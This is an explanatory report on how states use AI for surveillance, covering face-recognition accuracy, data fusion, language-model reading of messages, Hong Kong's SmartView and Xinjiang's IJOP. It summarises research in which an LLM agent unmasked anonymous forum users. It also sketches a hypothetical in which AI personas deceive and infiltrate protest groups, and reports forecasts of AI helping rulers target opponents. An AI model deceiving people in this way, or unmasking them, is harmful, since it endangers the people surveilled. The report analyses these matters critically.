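# How AI-based surveillance changes governance, and what AI safety should monitor in its use

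## What is AI-based surveillance, and what does a government need in order to use it?

AI-based surveillance is the use of machine learning to identify, track, interpret or score people from images, text, sound, location or records. Machine learning software derives rules from many examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. For instance, software trained on millions of labelled photographs can estimate how likely two pictures are to show the same face. Police forces, intelligence services and city governments use AI-based surveillance in both democracies and autocracies (governments whose rulers the public cannot remove through free and fair elections). *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six deployments, each a particular system used by a particular body, in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia.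 They include number-plate readers on American roads and British police vans with face-recognition cameras.

Long before AI, states monitored people through informers, telephone taps and officers watching camera screens. The Stasi, the East German secret police, is the usual example. All these methods need people to interpret what they collect. Someone needs about an hour to listen to an hour of tapped conversation, so the number of people a state could follow closely depended on how many others it could pay or pressure to follow them. Machine learning weakens this dependence because software can compare one face with a million others without an extra watcher. Sania and colleagues call the fall in cost and labour dramatic, but they rely on earlier literature for this claim and did not measure any savings themselves.

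Much digital surveillance involves no AI. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) gives separate chapters to face recognition, copying data from mobile phones, and spyware. Copying a seized phone or infecting one with spyware needs no machine learning, but AI is useful when someone has to search the phone's contents. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (Feldstein, 2019) singled AI out from other technologies for much the same reason: it links them and makes each more useful. Many of its examples were still plans, such as a Malaysian force's body cameras that would alert officers to wanted faces.

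### One photograph, five steps

In a hypothetical case, a hospital clerk named Mira joins a lawful protest outside a ministry, and a bystander posts a picture of her to a public channel.

1. Collection: a police unit saves the picture, along with recordings from the street cameras nearby.
2. Identification: software compares her face with the photographs in the identity-card register and returns her name.
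3. Data fusion: an analyst links the name to her address, her employer, her phone's movements and her bank payments, so that separate records become one file.
4. Inference: a program scores the file and marks her as a probable organiser, because she had telephoned eleven other people who were there.
5. Action: two officers wait for her at her tram stop, and a court fines her.

Much of this happened to Nikolay Glukhin, a Moscow resident, in August 2019. He rode the underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist holding a banner. The European Court of Human Rights recounted in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) that the anti-extremism unit of the underground police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel, learned his name and home address within two days, and arrested him at an underground station a week after his protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles,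 about 283 euros, for failing to give notice of a demonstration.

Collecting surveillance data depends little on AI. It requires cameras, storage and access, and the public supplies some of the data for free. Moscow had about 3,500 street and building cameras in 2017 and more than 220,000 in 2022. A government decree required the metro's highest-security stations to keep their data for at least thirty days and gave the police and the Federal Security Service access to it.

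AI changes identification more than any other part of surveillance. Face-recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and scores how close that list is to others on file. If the score passes a threshold set by the operator, the system reports a match. Police can use the software to search a register for the person in an old photograph, or to compare every passer-by with a watchlist in real time. Glukhin said that the Russian police did both to him. The Court could not confirm this from any record, since Russian law did not require the police to keep one. It accepted his account because the pictures contained nothing besides his face that would identify him, because nobody offered another explanation for how quickly the police had identified him, and because the government did not deny it when the judges asked. That inference is reasonable, but a log of the search would have been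 stronger evidence.

A 2020 United Nations report, which the Court reproduced, explains how face recognition differs from older filming of crowds. Many states already recorded demonstrations routinely, which had reduced some of the protection people get from being in a crowd. Face recognition lets states automatically identify all or many of the participants.

Data fusion is older than AI. An ordinary database can join records if every agency files people under the same identity number. Machine learning helps when the records do not match exactly, for example when a name is misspelled or a phone with no registered owner spends every night at the same address. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without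 a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic was then in dispute with the US military over contract terms. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) repeated the point and noted the lack of federal limits on what the government may do with the data it buys. Both sources describe what the technology and the law allow, but do not document an agency doing this to a whole population.

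Tools for drawing inferences about people are now widely available. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) lists several that anyone can use through a language model, including tools that sort texts by topic, map who is in contact with whom, and gauge the mood of a message. State systems already contain the same components. The paper cites Russia's Oculus Project, which automatically detects restricted material and monitors the people who share it. An officer can check a name against a passport, but an inferred label such as "probable organiser" is harder to check, since someone who made eleven calls may have been phoning members of her choir. Such mistakes become a bigger problem when a state uses these inferences for preventive repression, which targets people before they have organised or protested, because error rates that look small can then produce long lists of innocent people.

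Action has changed least. Officers went to Glukhin's home at about ten in the morning, missed him, and arrested him an hour later. After the arrest, the unit requested twenty minutes of recordings from each of twenty-two cameras at one station, more than seven hours of footage, and officers watched them and printed screenshots for the file. A district court heard the case, a city court heard the appeal, and the penalty was one small fine. Some penalties need fewer staff, since a computerised ticket gate can turn a passenger away without an officer present. Arrest, trial and prison still require people and buildings, and often a signature. Human review, in which a person checks the system's output before the state acts on it, also takes staff time.

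### Legibility

The software could return Mira's name only because a register already held her photograph. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott called this kind of groundwork legibility. He argued that states simplify a society and record it in standard forms so that distant officials can tax it, conscript from it and prevent rebellion. The premodern state, he wrote, knew little about its subjects' wealth, whereabouts or even identity.

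Fixed surnames were one of the remedies. Scott's Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) describes the Florentine census of 1427, which tried to list the inhabitants with their names, ages and property. About a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. This pattern matched the reach of the state's offices almost exactly. Scott called the fixed surname a precursor of photo identity cards and fingerprints. Face recognition continues that series, and it works best for a government that has already registered its people. According to an account quoted by the European Court, Russian police search passport and social-card photographs as well as pictures from social networks.

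Scott also described the harm such simplification does. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, because an assessor could count them from the street. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for generations. A program that scores telephone contacts has the same weakness, because it too measures only one feature, which people can change. An organiser who leaves her phone at home drops out of its results, while the choir still appears in them.

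### Observing, deterring and repressing

A state that gets better at the five steps may gain any of three capacities, which writers on the subject often treat as one. Observing people means finding out who they are, what they do and what they say. Deterring them means getting them to give up opposition because they expect consequences. Repressing them means using force, punishment or threats to stop them from opposing those in power.

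Observation deters only people who know or suspect that it happens and who worry enough about the consequences to stay at home. A secret system can therefore collect a lot of data without deterring anyone. Fear can also spread with very little observation, which was the principle of the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. An inspector in a central tower could see into any cell, but the prisoners could not see him, so they had to behave at all times as if he were watching. The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the panopticon a model of how institutions discipline people, and Sania and colleagues draw on him to explain chilling effects, in which people give up lawful speech and action because they may be watched. However, Bentham's prisoners were already confined and could be punished at once, whereas a city's inhabitants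 may reasonably doubt that they will be punished at all. The European Court wrote that face recognition at peaceful protests "could have a chilling effect", but this was a legal judgment about a risk and did not rest on a count of people who stayed away.

Observation also does not give a government the power to repress. If a hundred thousand people march and software identifies every one of them, the police still have only the cells and judges they had the day before, but they can choose whom to pursue and when. The account that the Court quoted describes Russian police bringing some cases more than six months after the event, once the time limit for the most common protest offence had risen to a year. Officers no longer had to seize people in the crowd, and they could time hearings so that a second charge counted as a repeated violation, which carries a heavier sentence. Officials could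 also have used the cameras against jaywalkers and fare dodgers, but the same account says police made no mass use of face recognition for this, and infers that its main purpose was political.

A government can also repress people it observes poorly. It can impose curfews or shoot into crowds without knowing who anyone is. The officials Scott describes did not know how much a district could bear, so they demanded too much, and people fled or revolted.

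Repression can even make it harder for rulers to learn what their subjects and officials really think, because people hide their views when criticism is punished. This is called the dictator's information problem. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, started from the point that rulers who can command worship cannot tell whether it is sincere. He gave the example of the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), which puts Wintrobe's idea into a formal model, adds that heavy repression leaves the opposition as unsure of the ruler's popularity as the ruler is. Autocrats have found ways to reduce the problem. Research by Martin Dimitrov, summarised by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, found that communist regimes grew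 skilled at gauging discontent through the party, state security and internal journalism. Cameras and message filters let a ruler learn much more about what people do, but it is less clear whether they reveal what people believe, since people who know that the state reads their messages have a reason to flatter it.

### Does AI remove the old limits on autocratic power?

Some writers argue that AI could make autocrats less dependent on other people. An autocrat needs people to read letters, make arrests and fire on crowds, and any of them may refuse. Amodei made this argument in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Magee's *Amodei Believes “AI-Enabled Autocracy” Could Be Imminent*, he holds that today's autocracies can go only as far as the humans who carry out their orders will go, and that AI could remove this limit. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies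 me," he wrote, in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that loyal AI systems in government could also help a leader find and target opponents, and that strikes and civil disobedience might lose their force if machines could do the work of strikers and soldiers. These are all forecasts, and those about replacing strikers and soldiers assume machines far more capable than a camera network with a face-matching program.

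The opposing view is that AI hides the limits from the ruler, or moves them. *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Farrell, Newman and Wallace, gives the first version. MediaPost quotes its claim that AI can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". The information problem suggests how this could happen. If frightened people post only praise, a program that learns from their posts will report contentment, and its precision will make the report more convincing. The essay is older than today's language models, but better models do not fix this problem, because it lies in what people are willing to write. The milder version is that the bottleneck moves. Once the Moscow police could identify people quickly, officers' and judges' time became scarce. Sania and colleagues take a similar position, arguing that AI systems do not originate authoritarian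 practices but extend their reach, cut their cost and make it harder to establish who is responsible.

The two camps are partly arguing about different steps. Amodei and Forethought are mainly concerned with action and what happens if it no longer requires willing people, while Farrell and colleagues are concerned with inference and whether the file on Mira is true. A government could automate action and still make wrong inferences, and it would then punish more people without understanding them any better. Judging how far any state has moved in that direction requires facts that few governments publish, such as how many officers, reviewers and judges it still employs for each person it punishes, and how often the people it marks as opponents turn out to be opponents.

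## What can a state observe now that it could not observe before?

Forty years ago, a police detective could recognise a suspect from a photograph, copy down her number plate, listen to her calls and guess who had written an anonymous letter, but only for a few people at a time, and only after somebody had decided that they mattered. Most AI surveillance techniques reproduce these skills, but they are now cheap enough to use on everyone in a crowd, and on old recordings of people who interested nobody at the time. Their accuracy varies widely, and results on passport-style photographs are a poor predictor of accuracy on footage from a wet street at night.

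### Recognising a face

Face-recognition software first finds a face in a picture, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable weights, converts the result into a vector, usually a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on photographs labelled by person, adjusting the weights until pictures of the same person give vectors that are close together and pictures of different people give vectors that are far apart. The software compares faces by the distance between their whole vectors, and no single number represents a feature such as the width of a nose.

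A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The software multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by both vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. If the operator raises the decision threshold, the system produces fewer false positives (innocent people flagged) and more false negatives (real targets missed).

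A passport gate compares two pictures and produces one score, while a search produces a score for every face in the register. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* describes two ways of running a search. The software can return only faces that score above a threshold, which suits mostly automatic decisions, or it can return a fixed number of the best candidates for an expert to judge. Without a threshold, the software always returns candidates, so if the person in the photograph is not in the register, the expert has to reject them all.

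The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement body, runs the main public tests of face recognition. It uses pictures that developers cannot download, such as mugshots, visa photographs and images from border kiosks, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). The table gives NIST's results for one-to-one comparison as of 19 October 2026, taken from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026). Neurotechnology has an interest in the results because it sells face-recognition software and enters it in these tests, but it also reports rivals that beat it. A miss is a failure to match two pictures of the same person.

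| Pictures compared | False matches allowed | Misses, best program | Misses, median program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photograph and border webcam | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa photograph and border webcam, head angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border webcam and unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

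Face recognition programs differ little in accuracy on good portraits but more on kiosk pictures, where the best program misses one matching pair in thirty and the median program misses about one in eight. The travellers stand still and cooperate, but many look down at the machine, and the camera cuts off part of some faces.

Searches of large registers also work well when the pictures are good. In a February 2023 NIST test, Idemia's software correctly matched 99.88 percent of searches in a collection of 12 million mugshots, as Biometric Update reported in *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In NIST's 2018 evaluation, for at least a tenth of images, where the person had aged a lot or the picture was poor, the right face often came up but scored no higher than a false match, so a human had to decide.

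### Why streets are harder

Face recognition is harder when people are not posing for the camera, as in the street. In 2017 NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* tested software on video of people who mostly did not notice the cameras. Many of the faces were small, unevenly lit or turned away. NIST therefore searched collections of only 48,000 people instead of the usual millions, according to its announcement, which Identity Week reprinted as *NIST report underlines realities in facial video analysis*. Software has improved greatly since then, but it cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. In 2025 the fifty-year review still described the standard tests on low-quality images as "far from being solved". Blur and low resolution can also raise the number of false positives, as *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes, so with a poor image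 police may find no one or be led to the wrong person.

London's Metropolitan Police avoid part of this problem by using mainly custody photographs for their watchlist, the set of known people against whom the cameras compare each face. One picture in each comparison is therefore usually good. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that the list holds about 17,000 people and that the police rely on custody photographs because stills from street cameras are not accurate enough.

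A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, the rate NIST allows in its mugshot test. If it compares each passer-by with 17,000 strangers, each has about a 16 percent chance of setting off a false alert, and a station with 100,000 passengers a day would produce about 16,000 false alerts daily. Live systems therefore need a far stricter threshold. The Metropolitan Police told Reuters that they had ten false alerts from more than three million faces in a year. If the watchlist held about 17,000 people throughout the year, the system made around 51 billion comparisons, with one false alert for about every five billion.

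This rate is very low, partly because the police set a strict threshold, which also lets more wanted people through. The police figures do not include a miss rate, and two London trials show why it matters. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that fixed cameras in the district of Croydon scanned 470,000 people in six months, with one false alert and 173 arrests. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. Perhaps few wanted people took those trains, or perhaps the system failed to recognise them. To find out, the police would have to put volunteers on the watchlist, send them past the cameras and count how many the system caught.

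A government less concerned about false stops than London's police could lower the match threshold and catch more of its targets with the same software. Accuracy figures from one country therefore do not carry over to another, even when both buy from the same company.

### Cars and unusual movements

Software can read number plates more easily than faces because governments designed plates to be read. It finds the plate, reads its characters and stores them with the time and place. It can also alert officers if the plate is on a list. The stored readings reveal more, because searching for one plate across hundreds of cameras shows the car's route, where it is parked overnight and which other cars often travel with it. A plate identifies the car and its registered owner, but not who was driving.

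Video anomaly detection flags unusual events without needing to identify anyone. Developers train a model on many hours of ordinary footage from a camera until it can predict the next moment. The system raises an alarm when the real picture differs strongly from the prediction. It measures how rare an event is in the training footage, and the operator judges whether the event is suspicious. In a pedestrian street, it may flag a wheelchair or a child on a skateboard but miss a pickpocket who walks like everyone else. If the training footage of a square included a protest every Friday, the system would classify a Friday protest as normal. Other video software learns from labelled examples of a particular thing, such as a fight or an abandoned bag, and misses whatever was not labelled.

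### Hong Kong's SmartView

Hong Kong's police have combined several of these techniques in one network. They launched SmartView, a programme of cameras in public places, in 2024 and switched on face recognition across it on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*. The network already counted people and read number plates. The police have installed about 5,000 cameras and receive about 6,000 feeds from other departments and public institutions, according to The Standard's *Police to activate facial recognition on SmartView security cameras next week* (2026). They plan to reach 60,000 cameras by 2028. At least four shopping malls have agreed to connect their cameras, and the first should be connected by the end of 2026.

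*Hong Kong police to introduce AI facial recognition to Smart View surveillance* (The Standard, 2026) describes two ways officers can use the face recognition. They can use a suspect's picture to search past recordings from chosen places and times, or request a live alert when a person comes into view. The police told The Standard that live alerts are mainly for missing people, such as those with dementia, and that families must authorise the use of the photographs. *Hong Kong to activate AI facial recognition across expanding SmartView network* (Biometric Update) also lists a "person of interest" as a target for live alerts, which could cover anyone the police want to find.

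The ability to search past footage for a face is the larger change. The police keep footage for up to 31 days, and records of face-recognition searches, including images, times and places, for up to 180 days. Suppose a man attends a small vigil unnoticed on the first of the month. If the police become interested in him on the twenty-fifth, they can search three weeks of recordings from places he may have visited. Officers could always have watched the recordings themselves, but they would have needed a strong reason to spend weeks doing so.

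An officer of at least inspector's rank must approve each search and tie it to an aim such as crime prevention, public safety or national security. Officers must also show that they need the footage and that the number of cameras and the period are proportionate. The police carry out all these checks themselves. A year before the launch, Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to increase the number of facial recognition cameras* reported that no independent watchdog effectively oversaw the force and that the city lacked clear rules on police use of AI.

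For now, the police also lack the computing power to analyse faces on every camera at once, but they can analyse them on particular cameras when a case requires it. More hardware would remove this limit without any change in the rules.

How well the system recognises people is unknown. The police credit SmartView with helping to solve nearly 2,200 cases and with more than 2,800 arrests, but they gave those figures before face recognition was running, so the figures are evidence for the cameras and not for the new software. When journalists asked whether the system could identify people in masks, the police commissioner, Joe Chow, declined to give its technical limits because, he said, criminals would exploit them. The Standard also reported that he hoped the system would deter would-be offenders, which it could do even if it were inaccurate, as long as people believed it was accurate.

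### Reading what people say and write

Transcription software turns recorded speech into text, so an officer can search a thousand hours of calls for one name. The software cuts a recording into short slices, measures how strong each pitch is in each slice, and predicts the most likely words from the resulting pattern. It can often separate speakers and mark when each of them spoke. It makes more errors when there is background noise, when people talk over each other, or when they speak a dialect that was rare in the training recordings. It also tends to replace an unfamiliar name with a common word, so a search for that name can miss it.

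Older programs searched messages for fixed keywords. An officer can now ask a language model, software that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, what a message means. "Bring the flour to where we fed the ducks" contains no forbidden word, but a model that also has the earlier conversation may work out that "flour" means leaflets and that the place is a park. The model can also translate the message and condense a month of chat into a paragraph. It may take a joke literally or add a detail that nobody wrote, and an officer who reads only the summary will not notice these errors.

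A hypothetical example illustrates the reduction in cost. Sixteen million people, about the population of East Germany, each produce 10,000 words a day in messages and speech, or 160 billion words in total. One person can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour day at 250 words a minute, so the state would need about 1.3 million readers, one for every twelve inhabitants. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At four tokens for every three words, the day's output is about 213 billion tokens.

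Model prices vary widely and change often, so the bill is best estimated for a range of prices.

| Assumed price per million tokens | Cost of reading one day's words |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | about $21,000 |
| $1 | about $213,000 |
| $5 | about $1.07 million |

Paying 1.3 million readers $20 a day each would cost about $27 million a day. The model is cheaper at every price in the table, and the highest price is less than seven cents a day per inhabitant. A state could spend even less by having a small model sort the messages and send only the doubtful ones to a better model.

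The table leaves out most of the costs of such a programme. The state must first obtain the words, and with encrypted messages it has to get into the phones or force the companies to help. If people spoke all 10,000 words at 150 words a minute, there would be about 18 million hours of sound a day. At an assumed five cents an hour, transcription would cost around $890,000 a day, some forty times the cheapest reading. The text, at 160 billion words, would take up roughly a terabyte and fit on one ordinary hard disk, but recordings need far more room. The table also excludes the cost of any text the model writes, for which vendors usually charge more than for the text it reads.

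People still have to follow up on the messages a model flags. If an average message has twenty words, there are eight billion messages a day, and a model that flags only one in 10,000 would produce 800,000 flags a day. Reading each flagged message for a minute would occupy about 1,700 officers full-time, before they visited anyone. Automated reading is therefore much less useful to a state that cannot tell which flags are worth an officer's time.

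### Joining records and naming anonymous accounts

Messages and camera images become far more useful once the state knows whom they concern. When records lack a shared identity number, data fusion software compares names, dates, addresses and movements, adds up the evidence that two records belong to the same person, and links them if the total passes a threshold. A match on a rare surname counts for more than a match on a common one. A wrong link can put a stranger's debts or travels into someone's file, and later inferences will draw on them.

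A few details are enough to single someone out. In a district with 10,000 residents, eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give 58,400 possible combinations. If the residents were spread evenly across these, about 84 percent would have a unique combination. A well-known American study by Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87 percent of the population. In a set of mobile-phone records, four points in space and time identified 95 percent of people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites both results as background to a newer question, which is whether people can also be identified from ordinary writing, where the details are not already sorted into fields that can be compared.

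The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, which show their real names and careers. A language model summarised what each user had written and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The researchers then gave each summary to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web by itself, and instructed it to identify the user. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 percent), gave wrong names for 25, and gave no name for most of the others. About nine in ten of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

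The researchers also tested the agent on real transcripts of interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. This number is less certain because the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

A larger experiment started from 987 known LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The procedure had four steps:

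1. Extract: a language model turns each person's posts into a short biography.
2. Search: software converts the biographies into vectors, much as it does with faces, and finds the hundred closest candidates.
3. Reason: a cheap model picks the likeliest candidate or none, and a more capable one checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: the model gives its confidence, and the researchers discard matches below a threshold.

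With the threshold set so that 99 percent of the proposed matches were right, the procedure found 45.1 percent of the people. Vector search alone found 4.4 percent, and an older method that compared listed attributes such as employer and city found 0.1 percent. Most of the improvement came from reasoning over a shortlist, which used to take an investigator an afternoon.

The procedure finds a smaller share of people as the number of candidate accounts grows, but the decline is slow. At 90 percent precision, it found 68 percent of people among 1,000 accounts and 55 percent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would find about 45 percent among a million accounts, but they did not test a pool that large.

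People who had publicly linked their accounts probably took little care to hide, and the researchers say their test profiles are easier than most. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to real accounts. This is less certain for a state, because every person in the LinkedIn test had an account among the candidates. The police often do not know whether the author they are looking for is in their files, and the less likely that is, the more of the proposed names will be wrong.

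Accounts are easier to link when their owners reveal more. In one test, researchers split each Reddit user's posts between two artificial accounts and tried to match the accounts using only film reviews. At 90 percent precision, they matched 3.1 percent of users who mentioned a single film in both halves, but 48.1 percent of those who mentioned ten or more. A person is still hard to find this way if she writes little under a false name and never about the subjects she discusses under her own.

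A government can often identify the person behind an account without matching text, by ordering a company to hand over the account's telephone number. Text matching matters most where the government cannot give such orders, for instance with exiles who write on foreign websites, or with posts that people published years ago, believing nobody would bother to identify them.

### What security agencies do with language models

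Lermen and colleagues showed that a few researchers with commercial models could unmask people, and they withheld their prompts and the agent to make misuse harder. Their experiment demonstrates a capability but does not show which police forces use it. Documented deployments mostly involve older forms of AI. Published accounts of SmartView mention face matching, people counting and plate reading, but no language model that reads messages, and the automatic searches of Russia's Oculus Project do not require one. The Straits Times quotes a 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, which warned that AI tools let the Chinese government "automate censorship, enhance surveillance and pre‑emptively suppress dissent". That warning covers many kinds of software and does not specify which agency uses a language model for which task.

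Infiltrating protest groups with AI personas is a scenario rather than a documented use. An agency would have a language model run hundreds of invented people, who would join group chats, make friends over several weeks and report who was planning what. Part of this is feasible, because existing models can keep up a conversation in character. The agency would still need telephone numbers, invitations and accounts with credible histories, and a group that meets its members in person could shut the personas out. Contracts, leaked instructions or a set of accounts traced to an agency would document actual use, which a model's ability to play the part does not.

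## Can AI find opponents before they act?

The Yangs, a farming family in eastern China, have spent sixteen years contesting the seizure of their land. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes how closely the police follow them. The government receives their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases and messages, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. In the past few years they have tried about twenty times to take their complaint to Beijing, and masked men have seized them, often before they could leave.

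The police can predict the Yangs' next move because they already know who the Yangs are and what they want. Moscow's police also already knew the past protesters whom, as Sania and colleagues recount, they arrested ahead of public holidays. Finding an opponent the police have never heard of is much harder, because software has to infer an intention from the ordinary behaviour of millions of people, nearly all of whom have no such intention. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept that AI can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects, but argue that it is far less reliable at picking unknown opponents out of a population.

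### The calibration dilemma

The trade-off between false positives and false negatives in face recognition also applies to programs that score people for risk. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and they argue that both errors do political damage. False positives take up officers' time, create grievances, and show people that obedience does not keep them safe. False negatives leave organisers free while the ruler's figures suggest that all is calm. Officials can have a person check each alert, but then alerts pile up and the state loses the speed it wanted from the software.

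The dilemma is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose 100 people in a population of one million are real targets, or one in 10,000, a rate the essay also uses. A test that is right for 99 percent of targets and 99 percent of innocents would flag 99 targets and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocents. Only about 1 percent of the 10,098 people flagged would be targets.

The general formula uses three quantities. If p is the base rate, t is the share of targets the test flags, and f is the share of innocents it flags, then the share of flagged people who are targets is

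p t / (p t + (1 − p) f)

When targets are rare, the false positive rate f matters far more than the detection rate t. Raising t from 99 to 100 percent adds one name to the list, while halving f removes about 5,000. For half the people on the list to be targets, f must be about as small as p, the share of the population who are targets. For this test, that means wrongly flagging only about one innocent person in 10,000.

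Prediction is harder still for the ruler because people adapt and officials distort the data. Once the police act on a keyword or a route, people avoid it, and patterns in last year's data become less useful. A local chief may suppress alerts if superiors demand stability, or inflate them if superiors demand vigilance. Companies add to the distortion when they exaggerate how reliable their software is.

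### Would better AI solve the problem?

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that more processing power would not solve the problem of false alarms, because real threats are so rare that even a highly accurate system will flag far more innocent people than threats. They are right that any test that makes mistakes involves some trade-off between missed threats and false alarms. But whether false alarms far outnumber real threats depends on the share of innocent people the system wrongly flags, and that share can fall.

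A stricter threshold is one way to lower it. Suppose the scores of innocent people and targets form two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart that one threshold gives the 99 percent in the example. The table shows whom the same software would flag at other thresholds.

| Innocents wrongly flagged | Targets on the list | Innocents on the list | Targets as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
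| 1 in 10 | 100 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82 | 100 | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 65 | 10 | 87% |

With the strictest threshold, the police would find about two thirds of the targets and wrongly flag only ten people. However, the bell curves overstate the software's accuracy. In a real population, some innocent people, such as a choir leader with many telephone contacts, look very much like organisers. A strict threshold may drop a cautious organiser from the list before it drops these innocent people.

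A second check also lowers f. Suppose officials retest the 10,098 flagged people with an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first test's. It would flag 98 of the 99 targets and about 100 of the 9,999 innocents, so about half the people still flagged would be targets. A third such test would leave 97 targets and one innocent.

In practice, the checks' errors are correlated because they share causes. If a database has linked a stranger's phone to the choir leader's file, every program that reads the file will make the same mistake. Two programs trained on the same arrest records will reproduce the prejudices of the officers who made the arrests. A human reviewer who sees a high score before opening the file may simply agree with it. If a fifth of the first test's false positives have a cause that also produces an error in the second test, the second test will leave about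 2,080 innocent people on the list, and only about 4.5 percent of the people on it will be targets. The second check still helps, but far less than it would if the errors were independent.

Predictions of dissent are also hard to check. Face-recognition developers can measure and reduce errors because they know which photographs show the same person, and Lermen and colleagues could check most of their account matches against known identities. Nobody can look up whether a particular clerk will organise a protest next spring. If the state detains her, it never learns what she would have done. If it then trains software on its detentions, the software learns to predict whom the police tend to detain. Better AI can therefore reduce errors in identification and record-keeping much more easily than errors about intentions.

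### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, have tried to pick out suspects from the region's entire population of about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. After riots in 2009 in which hundreds of people died, officials concluded that the police had missed the warning signs, according to engineers Kang interviewed. The government then set out to combine data from banks, railways and telephone companies. This effort led to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which was in use when mass detentions began in late 2016.

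Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from the phone app officials use to communicate with it. The campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes the source code and reconstructs many of the app's screens. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they learned what tasks the platform assigned to officials but much less about how the central system selected people.

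The platform receives data from street cameras, some of them with face recognition, from checkpoints, and from devices that record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also receives records of electricity use, petrol purchases and parcel deliveries. Officials collect the rest by hand. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials on regular home visits, and the app prompts them to enter details such as a person's height, blood type, car colour and bank account. They also record whether the person uses any of 51 "suspicious" network tools, including WhatsApp. The platform files all this under the person's identity-card number, so it can join most records without machine learning.

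An alert about electricity illustrates how an ordinary record becomes a suspicion:

1. The platform finds that someone has used an unusual amount of electricity and sends an official the meter reading and dates.
2. The official investigates the reason.
3. The official picks an answer from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation, farming or "no explanation".
4. The official reports whether the police should investigate in depth.

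Other alerts concern people who buy petrol for a car registered to someone else, leave the district where they are registered, stay abroad "too long", or have a relative with a new phone number. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform appears to work by simple if-then rules, such as flagging a driver for investigation if they are not the car's registered owner, but could not establish how far the central system also uses more advanced methods. Sania and colleagues conclude from published investigations that simple rules determined detentions, and that the advanced technology was in the cameras and other tools that gathered the data. Administrators also calculated risk scores. According to Kang, these often started at 100 points, with deductions for growing a beard, being between the ages of 15 and 55, or being Uyghur.

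Some of the rules target attempts to avoid surveillance. The platform sends officials to look for phones that have gone "off-grid". *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), a leaked document from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command, the party body that directed the crackdown, lists at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times with the same identity card. Such rules weaken the argument that people can defeat prediction by adapting, since adapting can itself make them conspicuous. But they also catch people who have only lost a phone or changed to a cheaper contract.

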